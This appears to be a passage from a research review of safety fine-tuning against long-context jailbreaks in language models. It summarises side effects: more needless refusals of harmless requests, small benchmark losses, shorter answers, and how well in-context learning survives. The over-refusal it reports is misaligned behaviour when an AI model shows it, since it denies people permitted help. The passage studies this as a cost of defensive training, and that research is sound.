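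The wording of the training answers also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), training on explicit statements of refusal raised needless refusals. Training only on the reasons for declining kept safety similar and produced the fewest needless refusals. Most of this advantage remained when the reasons were cut to one sentence, about as long as a typical refusal statement, so their length was not the main cause.

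Other abilities can also decline. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that MTSA lowered Llama's score on school mathematics from 78.1% to 74.8% and its score on LongBench v2, a test of long-context ability, from 27.0% to 24.5%. Huang and colleagues found no such loss, and their models' average scores on long-context tasks rose slightly. But none of their benchmarks measured needless refusals, so they could have missed a model that had learned to refuse harmless requests when given long documents.

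Ackerman and Panickssery checked side effects more thoroughly. After fine-tuning, their model refused fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. Its answers in long harmless conversations remained appropriate, but a judge preferred the original model's answers in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

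They also tested whether the trained model could still learn from examples. With no instructions, it had to infer from up to 64 examples that it should label each digit in a string as even or odd. The trained model did this as well as the original, which suggests that training can teach a model to ignore examples of harmful behavior without weakening in-context learning as a whole. But the task resembles the number puzzles they had included in training to protect this ability. A better test would use a skill that the training data did not protect, such as learning an unfamiliar writing style from a hundred examples.
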